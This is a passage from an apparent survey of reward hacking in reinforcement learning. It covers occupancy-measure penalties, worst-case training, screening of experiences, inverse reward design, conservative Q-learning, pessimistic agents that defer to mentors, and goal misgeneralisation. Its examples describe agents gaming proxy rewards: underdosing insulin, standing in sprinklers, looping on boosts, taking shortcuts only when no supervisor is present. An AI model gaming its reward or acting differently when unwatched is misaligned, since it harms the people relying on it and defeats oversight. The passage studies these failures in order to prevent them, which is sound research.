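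An alternative is to penalise the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, over either states alone or states and actions together. With KL, the state-and-action divergence equals the state divergence plus the average action divergence, so it is 1.59 for the garage and still 4.5 for the change of arm. Using states alone avoids penalising the change of arm, but it also misses any harm that depends on the action itself.

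Laidlaw and colleagues found a realistic case of drift in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The agent chose insulin doses, and its proxy reward prioritised keeping insulin costs low. It learned to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy would, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

### What counts as reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues needed a definition of reward hacking to work out when an occupancy penalty helps. Defining it as any case where optimising the proxy lowers the true reward is too broad, because that includes training an agent on the negative of the true reward, which nobody would call a proxy. The definition also needs a threshold for how poor the results must be, since mediocre results don't necessarily indicate hacking.

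"Correlated Proxies" defines both a proxy and reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, but the two can differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Reward models fitted to data can meet the first condition. If a model's mean squared error is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 0.9. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than an earlier one by Skalse and colleagues, under which almost any proxy that isn't a rescaled copy of the true reward is hackable. Oddly, under the paper's definition, an agent can exploit an obvious flaw without "hacking"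 as long as it still beats the reference policy, which is easy if that policy is poor.

### A lower bound on the true reward

Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy, π the new policy and $\pi_0$ the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

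Here $J$ is a policy's average reward under its occupancy measure μ, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, and ρ is the correlation between the rewards. $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. The left side is the gain in true reward, which nobody can observe. The right side depends on the gain in proxy reward, the divergence and the correlation.

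Suppose ρ is 0.8, so that $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ is 0.6. A policy that raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation with a divergence of 1 must raise the true reward by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. A policy that raises the proxy by 1.5 with a divergence of 9 has a lower bound of −0.375, so it might be worse than the reference policy even though its proxy score is higher. If ρ is 0.3, the first policy's guaranteed gain falls to 0.15.

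The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtracts ρ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the proxy's error, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under that policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to another distribution can raise the mean error by at most its standard deviation, √(1 − ρ²), times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Any gain in the proxy beyond that limit has to come from the true reward.

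Chi-squared divergence replaces KL because the correlation fixes the variance of the error but not how extreme its rare values are, and a small KL divergence does not protect against rare, extreme errors. In the earlier example of rewards with a $1/t^2$ tail, a policy could gain 10 points of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, but its chi-squared divergence stays near 100. With a still heavier tail, such as $1/t^{1.5}$, the chi-squared divergence also shrinks towards zero and no longer gives this protection.

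Dropping the terms that don't depend on the new policy gives the objective

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

A better proxy therefore needs a smaller penalty weight, λ. Copying the reference policy always gives a bound of zero, so an agent that maximised this objective with the right λ could never do worse than the reference policy, but it might not do better. For every correlation ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Designers also have to guess ρ, because measuring it requires the true reward.

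Action penalties have no comparable guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with an example much like the kitchen and garage, in which a policy slightly more likely to permanently leave a good state increases the penalised objective but lowers the true reward. The result holds for KL, chi-squared and a wide family of similar divergences.

### Estimating the penalty

In a large environment, nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, *occupancy-regularised policy optimisation* (ORPO), estimates the ratio between the two measures by repeating four steps.

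1. Run the new policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions each one produces.
2. Train a second neural network, the *discriminator*, to tell which policy a record came from. If the new policy produces a certain state and action nine times as often as the reference policy, an ideal discriminator gives odds of nine to one.
3. Average these odds over the new policy's records and subtract 1, which estimates the chi-squared divergence.
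4. Subtract from each proxy reward the amount λ × (odds − 1)/√χ², and update the new policy with an ordinary learning algorithm.

The agent loses 2 points if the odds are nine, the estimated divergence is 4 and λ is 0.5. Very large odds made training unstable, so Laidlaw and colleagues capped the penalty and ignored the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimated the divergence. The cap weakens the penalty for the rarest states and actions, where it should be strongest in theory.

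### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks. Two were the glucose simulator and the traffic task in which cars had blocked the on-ramps. In the third, an agent sets lockdown rules in a pandemic simulator, and its proxy reward omits the political damage the rules do. In the fourth, a robot in a gridworld waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where it sees every tomato as watered. The fifth is language-model training.

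The traffic reference policy imitated a model of human driving, the glucose policy imitated a standard insulin controller, and the pandemic policy imitated a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies. The tomato robot's reference policy was one trained on the true reward, with 10% of its actions replaced by random ones. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs at the best penalty weight.

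| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
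| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Occupancy penalties had the clearest advantage in the glucose task. The best one closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward, while no action penalty improved on the reference policy. In traffic, the best occupancy penalty closed 84% of the gap and an action penalty closed 73%, so the advantage was small. In the pandemic task, the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap.

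The choice of occupancy measure also matters. Comparing states alone worked best in the pandemic task, but in the traffic task the chi-squared version of this comparison barely beat the reference policy and did worse than both action penalties.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which a designer couldn't do. In the traffic task, the best weight for the state-and-action chi-squared penalty scored −1.15, but a quarter of that weight scored −54.35, nearly as bad as no penalty. Too high a weight can also fail: in the glucose task, setting λ to $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, the highest value the theorem ever gives, scored −113.3, well below the reference policy's −72.6. In theory this shouldn't happen, so the likely cause is an error in the estimated penalty or in the training.

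For a chatbot that gives one reply per prompt, penalising unfamiliar outcomes is the same as penalising unfamiliar actions, because the reply is the only action and doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore had only the choice of divergence to test in this setting. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a small reward model and used a much larger one as the true reward. At its best weight, chi-squared reached a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL at its best and 16.37 for the reference policy. The more useful difference is that chi-squared beat the reference policy at five of the nine weights they tried, and KL at only two.

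Other work favours chi-squared. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) makes a theoretical case for using it when training directly on preference data, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites evidence that a mixed chi-squared penalty limits over-optimisation better than KL. However, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL was still the most popular choice in 2026, and many alternatives disappeared after one generation of models.

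### A second test of the same penalty

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) retrained ORPO in the same five environments. They noticed that its discriminator received only a few updates per round and was often inaccurate. In traffic and in the tomato gridworld, the agent still visited states and actions that the reference policy never visited. The correlation gives no information about the true reward there, so the guarantee doesn't apply. In traffic, training the discriminator more thoroughly roughly halved these visits.

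They also proposed a stricter method. It considers every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and trains the agent against the worst one. If $g$ is the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, the guaranteed gain in true reward becomes

$$\rho\, g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

In the example with ρ at 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, this raises the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.8. For the policy with a gain of 1.5 and a divergence of 9, the guarantee rises only from −0.375 to −0.359.

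| Average true reward | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | Not tested | 7.96 |
| Worst-case training | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |

ORPO improved on the reference policy in four environments but did worse than it in the pandemic task, which counts as reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition. A better discriminator fixed this but lowered the true reward in the traffic task and the tomato gridworld.

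Liu and colleagues also calculated the lowest true reward each policy could have, given the assumed correlation. Even with worst-case training, this was lower than the reference policy's reward in all five environments, by 0.1 standard deviations for the language model and by 268 in traffic. The improvements observed in practice are good evidence that the penalty often works, but the theorem didn't guarantee any of them.

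Worst-case training also depends heavily on the assumed correlation. In the tomato gridworld, it scored 8.24 with a correlation of 0.4, but 0.13 with 0.1 and 0.16 with 0.7, both far below the reference policy's score. Liu and colleagues chose the correlation with the best worst-case score, which at least doesn't require knowing the true reward.

### When no penalty weight works

A penalty can separate good behaviour from hacking only if the good behaviour is close enough to the reference policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether it is by training three policies in each of four gridworlds. The *frozen* policy learned in a version of the gridworld without the feature that made hacking possible, and then stopped learning. The *hacking* policy learned from the proxy reward in the full version,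 and the *intended* policy learned from the true reward. They then checked whether any penalty weight λ would rank the intended policy above the other two, with the frozen policy as the reference.

Let $J$ be a policy's proxy return and $D$ its divergence from the frozen policy, with subscripts for the frozen, intended and hacking policies. The weight has to satisfy

$$\lambda\, D_I < J_I - J_F \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\,(D_H - D_I) > J_H - J_I.$$

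Suppose the frozen policy earns a reward of 10, the intended policy 14 and the hacking policy 20. If the intended policy's divergence is 2, it beats the frozen policy only when λ is below 2.

| Divergence of the hacking policy | Weights that rank it below the intended policy | Weights that meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Above 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 4 | Above 3 | None |
| 1 | None | None |

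The hacking policy therefore has to be much further away than the intended one, and the required distance grows with the proxy reward it earns.

In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards but can earn a spurious bonus by moving it down. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present. Tomato Watering has a bucket that makes every tomato look watered, and Rocks and Diamonds has a switch that makes worthless rocks earn more reward than diamonds. Opryshko and colleagues had to make the learned policies somewhat random, since divergences between deterministic policies are often infinite. They either chose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their Q-values ("soft") or acted at random 5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of ten runs in which at least one weight worked.

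| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | √χ² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft | KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% random | √χ² | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 5% random | KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Even where a weight existed in every run, it might have been a different one each time.

The intended policy can be as far from the frozen reference policy as the hacking policy is, because the reference policy's skills carried over only imperfectly to the full gridworld. An agent that does the job properly there may spend most of its time in states the reference policy seldom reached. A divergence measures how far behaviour has moved, but not whether it has improved. Similarly, the laser and the acid were both new to the surgeons, so newness alone did not show which was better.

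The zeros are weaker evidence against occupancy penalties than they seem. The test compares only three policies, and a penalised agent might settle on a fourth that improves on the reference policy without hacking. The result also depends on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato robot started from a nearly competent policy, and an occupancy penalty worked very well. The penalty seems most useful for improving behaviour that is already good, and least useful when the agent still has a lot to learn.

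### Screening what the agent learns from

Opryshko and colleagues propose letting the agent move any distance from its starting behaviour while controlling which experiences it learns from.

1. The agent first learns a reward model and Q-values from data that contain no hacking.
2. When a new reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the algorithm makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
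3. It scores how both copies would behave, using the agent's current reward model and Q-values.
4. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the algorithm discards that experience.

In Box Moving, a copy of the agent that learns from the spurious bonus keeps pushing the box down. This behaviour scores low under the current reward model, so the agent itself never learns from the bonus. If the scores are never wrong by more than ε, accepting an experience can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out.

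The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks. Looking ahead was essential, since comparing policies before and after a single learning step didn't reliably prevent hacking. By the time the behaviour changed, the Q-values were already higher for the hack.

Much of the benefit may come from the clean data. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the screening and kept the original reward model fixed, the agent still did as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. With no clean data, the full method did no better than an ordinary agent. In Tomato Watering, the experimenters also had to supply the method with a world model that stayed accurate despite the bucket.

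The screening slowed training on the robot tasks by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2. It also can't catch a hack that the reward model already scores highly. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for picking up boosts learned to collect them repeatedly instead of following the course. If the reward model had learned to give boosts a high score, the screening would let through every experience that led to this behaviour.

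## Can an agent be made cautious exactly where its knowledge runs out?

The boat-racing agent would have done better if its reward model had marked the high score it gave to boosts as uncertain. An agent that could identify which of its estimates rested on little evidence could be careful about those and act freely everywhere else. It could even make large changes to a room if it had good evidence about the result and about whether people would like it. Designs of this kind make the agent assume the worst about whatever its evidence leaves open, or ask for help, rather than penalising change itself.

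### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design interprets a reward in light of the situations its designer had in mind. In the main example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. None of the engineer's test maps contains lava, and the reward doesn't mention it. A robot that takes this reward literally gets no penalty for crossing lava, so it drives in. But a reward that forbade lava would have led to the same behaviour on every test map, so the engineer's choice of reward is no evidence that lava is acceptable.

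Suppose the true reward is a list of weights $w$ multiplied by features of the robot's route, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the engineer wrote, and let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the robot's routes when it follows them on the test maps. The robot's belief about the true weights is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\kappa\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}.$$

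$P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it reads the engineer's reward. The exponential is larger for weights that score the behaviour on the test maps highly, and κ sets how good the robot assumes the engineer is at writing rewards. $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward the engineer could have written, which corrects for weights that score all behaviour highly. No route on the test maps crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero and the robot learns nothing about it.

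Uncertainty alone doesn't change what the robot does. Suppose reaching the target earns 1 point and each step loses 0.1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava square, while a detour takes eight steps and avoids the lava. If the robot thinks the lava weight is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2, the direct route is worth 0.6 on average and the detour 0.2, so a robot that maximises the average still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample plausible weights and choose the route with the best worst-case value. The direct route is worth −1.4 in the worst case and the detour is still worth 0.2, so the robot takes the detour.

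A robot planning for the worst case needs something to compare each route with, much as an impact penalty needs a baseline. This is because adding the same features to every route can change which route is best in the worst case, though not which is best on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried comparing routes with the starting state, the average features from the test maps, and the other available routes. The average features worked best in a pilot study, probably because the new maps were much like the old ones. With the starting state as the comparison, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure.

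The 2017 experiments on inverse reward design used new maps that were 5% lava. Robots using the method reliably avoided the lava when they had a separate feature for each type of terrain. When some squares registered as target on one sensor and as grass on another, the robots headed for the target that registered on both. In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw readings per square. It still avoided lava when the engineer's reward was a linear function of those readings. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it as target.

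A robot that avoids lava for this reason will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having the robot ask the designer about such cases. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the rewards the robot considers. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there might be no way to weight those colors that matched what the designer wanted.

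### Marking down what the data don't cover

An agent that learns from a fixed set of records faces a similar problem even if its reward is correct. It can't try an action to check its estimate of the action's value, and when it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one it has overestimated. Suppose ten rarely tried actions are all worth 5, and the error in each estimate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 6.5 on average. The agent then uses that figure to value the steps that lead to the action, so it overestimates those steps too.

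*Conservative Q-learning*, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the Q-values of actions that the records cover poorly. For each state in the records, a basic version of the method minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

- $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]$ is the average Q-value of the actions that the new policy μ would take. Minimising it pushes those values down.
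- $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]$ is the average Q-value of the actions in the records, $D$. The minus sign means that minimising the whole expression pushes these values up, so an action that is common in both places is barely affected.
- The squared term is the ordinary learning error. The target $y$ is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
- The number α sets how much caution counts against accuracy.

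Setting the derivative to zero shows what the agent learns for each action:

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{D(a)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose a delivery robot's records show it using a corridor 98% of the time and a ramp 2% of the time, with estimated values of 5 for the corridor and 8 for the ramp. Each route's value is lowered by α times r − 1, where r is the new policy's rate of using that route divided by the recorded rate, and α is 0.1. If the new policy uses the ramp half the time, r for the ramp is 25 and the ramp's value falls from 8 to 5.6. If it always uses the ramp, r is 50 and the value falls to 3.1. With this penalty, the best policy uses the ramp about 31% of the time. If the records had covered both routes equally, the best policy would use the ramp every time.

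The average reduction across the policy's actions is α times the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the records. The penalty is therefore mathematically close to Laidlaw and colleagues', though this method compares actions within a state and treats the recorded rewards as true. If the records reward a cleaning robot for covering its camera, the method will lower that action's value only if the action is rare in the records. The penalty applies only in states found in the records. In a completely new state, the Q-values are whatever the neural network produces.

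*Conservative objective models*, which Brandon Trabucco and colleagues proposed in 2021, apply the same idea to design problems. Engineers might have a table of robot bodies and how fast each one walked, and want to design a faster body. They fit a model to the table, then adjust a design step by step to raise its predicted speed. This search tends to find designs whose speed the model overestimates. The conservative method therefore runs the same kind of search during training, starting from the recorded designs. It lowers the model's predictions for the designs the search reaches and raises them for the recorded ones.

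In the floor-scrubbing example, engineers had seen only amounts between 0 and 3. A sufficiently conservative model would predict a low score for 20, which ruins the varnish, even though it had no information about varnish. It would probably also predict a low score for 10, the best amount.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an ideal agent that is pessimistic about the whole world, including where its rewards come from. The agent keeps a list of possible world models and updates its belief in each as it observes more. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across those models.

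Suppose a robot can use a familiar corridor or a new lift, and has three main models of the building.

| World model | Belief | Value of lift | Value of corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift works well | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lift is slow | 30% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Lift is faulty | 8% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If β is 0.85, the robot considers only the first two models and takes the lift. If β is 0.95, it also considers the third and takes the corridor.

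A robot this cautious might never find out that the lift is safe, so Cohen and Hutter give it a *mentor*, a person or a trusted policy that can act in its place. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs. It hands over the decision if the mentor's value under those models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero.

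Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice, though the mentor might. Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true world model μ. The proof uses a second model that makes the same predictions as μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the initial belief in this second model divided by the belief in μ.

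Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities. If β is high enough, the second model always stays among those the agent considers. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or hands over to the mentor. The second model keeps the agent safe here, although a model of the same form, which predicted ordinary behaviour until some new event, made an ideal imitator unsafe in the proof about KL penalties.

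Nobody has to describe E, or even think of it, but the required level of pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the agent initially assigns the true model a probability of 1%, and the second model is a thousandth as probable as the true one. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, β has to be at least 0.9999999. If the agent first watched the mentor until its belief in the true model rose to 50%, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

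The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that a program within certain limits on time and memory can recognise E, and that the true rewards never fall below some small positive number. Cohen and Hutter don't assume that the mentor is safe, but an unsafe mentor could still cause a disaster. The agent is impossible to compute for any realistically large set of models. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor.

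The agent can still improve on the mentor where the evidence is strong. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. However high β is, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

This kind of caution doesn't distinguish good new events from bad ones, or important ones from trivial ones. For example, the moment when the agent's clock first reaches a thousand steps is unprecedented. No action avoids that moment, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would hand the step over to its mentor.

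### Asking for help before a catastrophe

An agent that can ask for help needs a rule for when to ask. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied such rules in a setting where mistakes can be permanent. At each step, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities for the actions it takes across all steps. This is far harder than keeping the average error low. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has an error rate of only 0.1%, but if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 23,000.

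The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from seeing what the mentor does. It can therefore learn something from one situation about another only if similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalisation*. If $m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$ and $p(x,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe there, they assume that

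$$\big|p(x, m(x)) - p(x, m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

An action that the mentor took in a nearby situation is therefore almost as safe as the action the mentor would take now.

Even with this assumption, the problem can't be solved in general. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and asking for help in one section teaches the agent nothing about the others. The wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000 if $L$ is 1. If the agent can ask for help 1,000 times in a million steps, it has to guess in at least 9,000 of the sections and will guess wrong in about half of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 0.001%, compared with 100% for the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero can fail in this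 way.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that isn't too flexible. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension or finite VC dimension, two standard measures of how many arbitrary patterns a class can fit. If only the VC dimension is finite, situations must also be reasonably spread out, not concentrated on a few points that an adversary picks.

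The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a check for unfamiliar situations. The learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy, queries the mentor at random times, and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers, which keeps mistakes rare. Before the agent acts on a proposal, it looks for the nearest past situation in which it saw the mentor take the proposed action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help, which limits the harm any one mistake can do.

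As the number of steps $T$ grows, the difference between the mentor's and the agent's total chances of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero, and so does the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help. But both can fall very slowly if a situation has many features. The table shows the main term of each bound after a million steps, without constants or logarithms.

| Number of features | Extra chance of catastrophe | Share of steps with a request for help |
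|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

These figures only illustrate the trend, since the missing constants could make them much larger. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding any application that has no nearly safe mentor. In a truly strange situation there may be no such mentor, because people's judgement may also be unreliable there.

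Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a later proof by the same group that covers environments where actions affect later states and nobody can reset the agent. The proof shows that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor in the long run while asking for help less and less often. Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm has to measure the similarity between states perfectly, which is unrealistic.

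### Holding back without a mentor

If no mentor is available, an agent can still do nothing or quit. Developers can use the prompt to invite a language-model agent to quit. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step, the agent either *commits* and follows that policy, or *abstains* and earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what committing would have earned.

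Liaw and Plaut treat one situation, the origin, as fully familiar, and committing there has a positive reward. A situation's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. They assume that the reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so it can't drop suddenly. The agent has to know $L$ and follows three rules.

1. Abstain in any situation further from the origin than ln T, where T is the total number of steps.
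2. Divide the area within that distance into small boxes, and keep an average of the rewards earned in each.
3. Commit in a box unless even an optimistic estimate of its reward is below zero.

The agent is therefore cautious only beyond the boundary. Inside it, when the agent is unsure about a box, it assumes the best, much as an ordinary learning algorithm would.

Liaw and Plaut prove that if each situation is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's average shortfall per step, compared with always making the better choice, falls to zero as T grows. They also prove that some such caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an algorithm that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is extremely unfamiliar, no algorithm can learn safely, so the agent might as well abstain every time.

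The bound is weak in practice. With one feature and a million steps, its main term is about 1.9 per step before constants. An agent that always abstains loses at most 1 per step, so the bound doesn't yet show that the algorithm does any better than that. After a billion steps, the main term falls to about 0.43 per step, and it shrinks much more slowly with more features.

This result also doesn't match what people usually mean by a catastrophe. With a million steps, the boundary is 13.8 units from the origin, so the agent can lose about 13.8 points in a single experiment inside it if $L$ is 1. It then has plenty of time to make up the loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error in their model becomes tolerable if $T$ is large enough, but a fatal crash does not become tolerable however long the car keeps driving afterwards.

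### Can the agent tell when it is somewhere new?

Both sets of theorems assume the agent has a correct measure of distance. Real agents have to learn one, and experiments with video games suggest that this is hard when the change that matters is small.

In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which is always at the far right during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that when the coin is somewhere else, the trained agent still goes skilfully to the right-hand wall and ignores the coin. In Maze, an agent trained with the reward always in the upper right corner kept going there after the reward had moved. Training gave these agents no way to tell whether the goal was the object or the place. An agent that noticed the two were no longer together could ask which one people meant.

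Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent would notice an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. A second agent, trained with coins in random places, served as the mentor and chose the next action whenever the first one asked. They compared methods for deciding when to ask, running each on 1,000 levels. With five of the methods, the agent asked when it seemed unsure which action to take, for example when its most likely action had an unusually low probability. Two others used Deep-SVDD, a detector that learns what normal observations look like and scores how far a new one departs from them. One applied the detector to the raw image, and the other applied it to the agent's internal representation of the image.

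Every method did better than never asking for help. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat the five methods based on uncertainty about actions and roughly matched Deep-SVDD. The uncertainty-based agents mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. They rarely asked when the coin appeared in the middle of a level, although that was the only important difference from training.

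To find out how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels themselves, which a real designer couldn't do. Both easily beat every other method. The controller that received the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of the steps where the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller that received only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of the steps with the coin visible and 13.4% of those without it. This second controller had learned to ask near ledges, which often had coins on them.

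Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal representation probably doesn't include the coin. During training, the agent could win by going right, so it didn't need to track the coin. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since the representation might include the coin even if the controller ignores it. If the explanation is right, no method that relies on the agent's own representation can detect that the coin has moved.

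Plaut summarises a larger follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two simple rules for when to ask did best. Under one, the agent asks when its most likely action has a low probability. Under the other, which they call Heuristic, it asks with the same small probability at every step. This rule was the random baseline in 2024. In the new set-up it works like a timer. With a 1% chance per step, the agent has asked by step 50 in 39% of cases and by step 200 in 87%, and an agent still playing after 200 steps has probably missed the coin.

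The more sophisticated detectors, Deep-SVDD and an ensemble of agents, didn't beat a rule that decides at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask for help. The differences were modest, with average returns ranging from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10. The group also tested Maze and reached the same overall conclusion across the two games. Low action probabilities may have worked better than in 2024 because a single request at the wall now brought in a mentor who could go back for the coin.

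These results don't show that detectors fail in general. Plaut suggests that they do poorly here because a small yellow object in a new position is a much subtler change than the ones researchers usually test them on. Every CoinRun level also has a new layout, so a detector has to distinguish the one novelty that matters from many that don't. Impact measures have the same problem with irrelevant changes, such as the movement of dust particles and spinning fans.

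More varied training can help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins placed at random in the last 20% of each training level, and the agent found coins anywhere in the test levels. This is easy to do, but it works only if the designer already suspects that the coin's position matters.

The timer, which makes the agent ask for help when a level is taking too long, works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm. An agent that asks late can still get the coin. Plaut proposes changing the game so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal. An agent relying on the timer would then often ask too late.

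## Do these penalties work on language-model agents?

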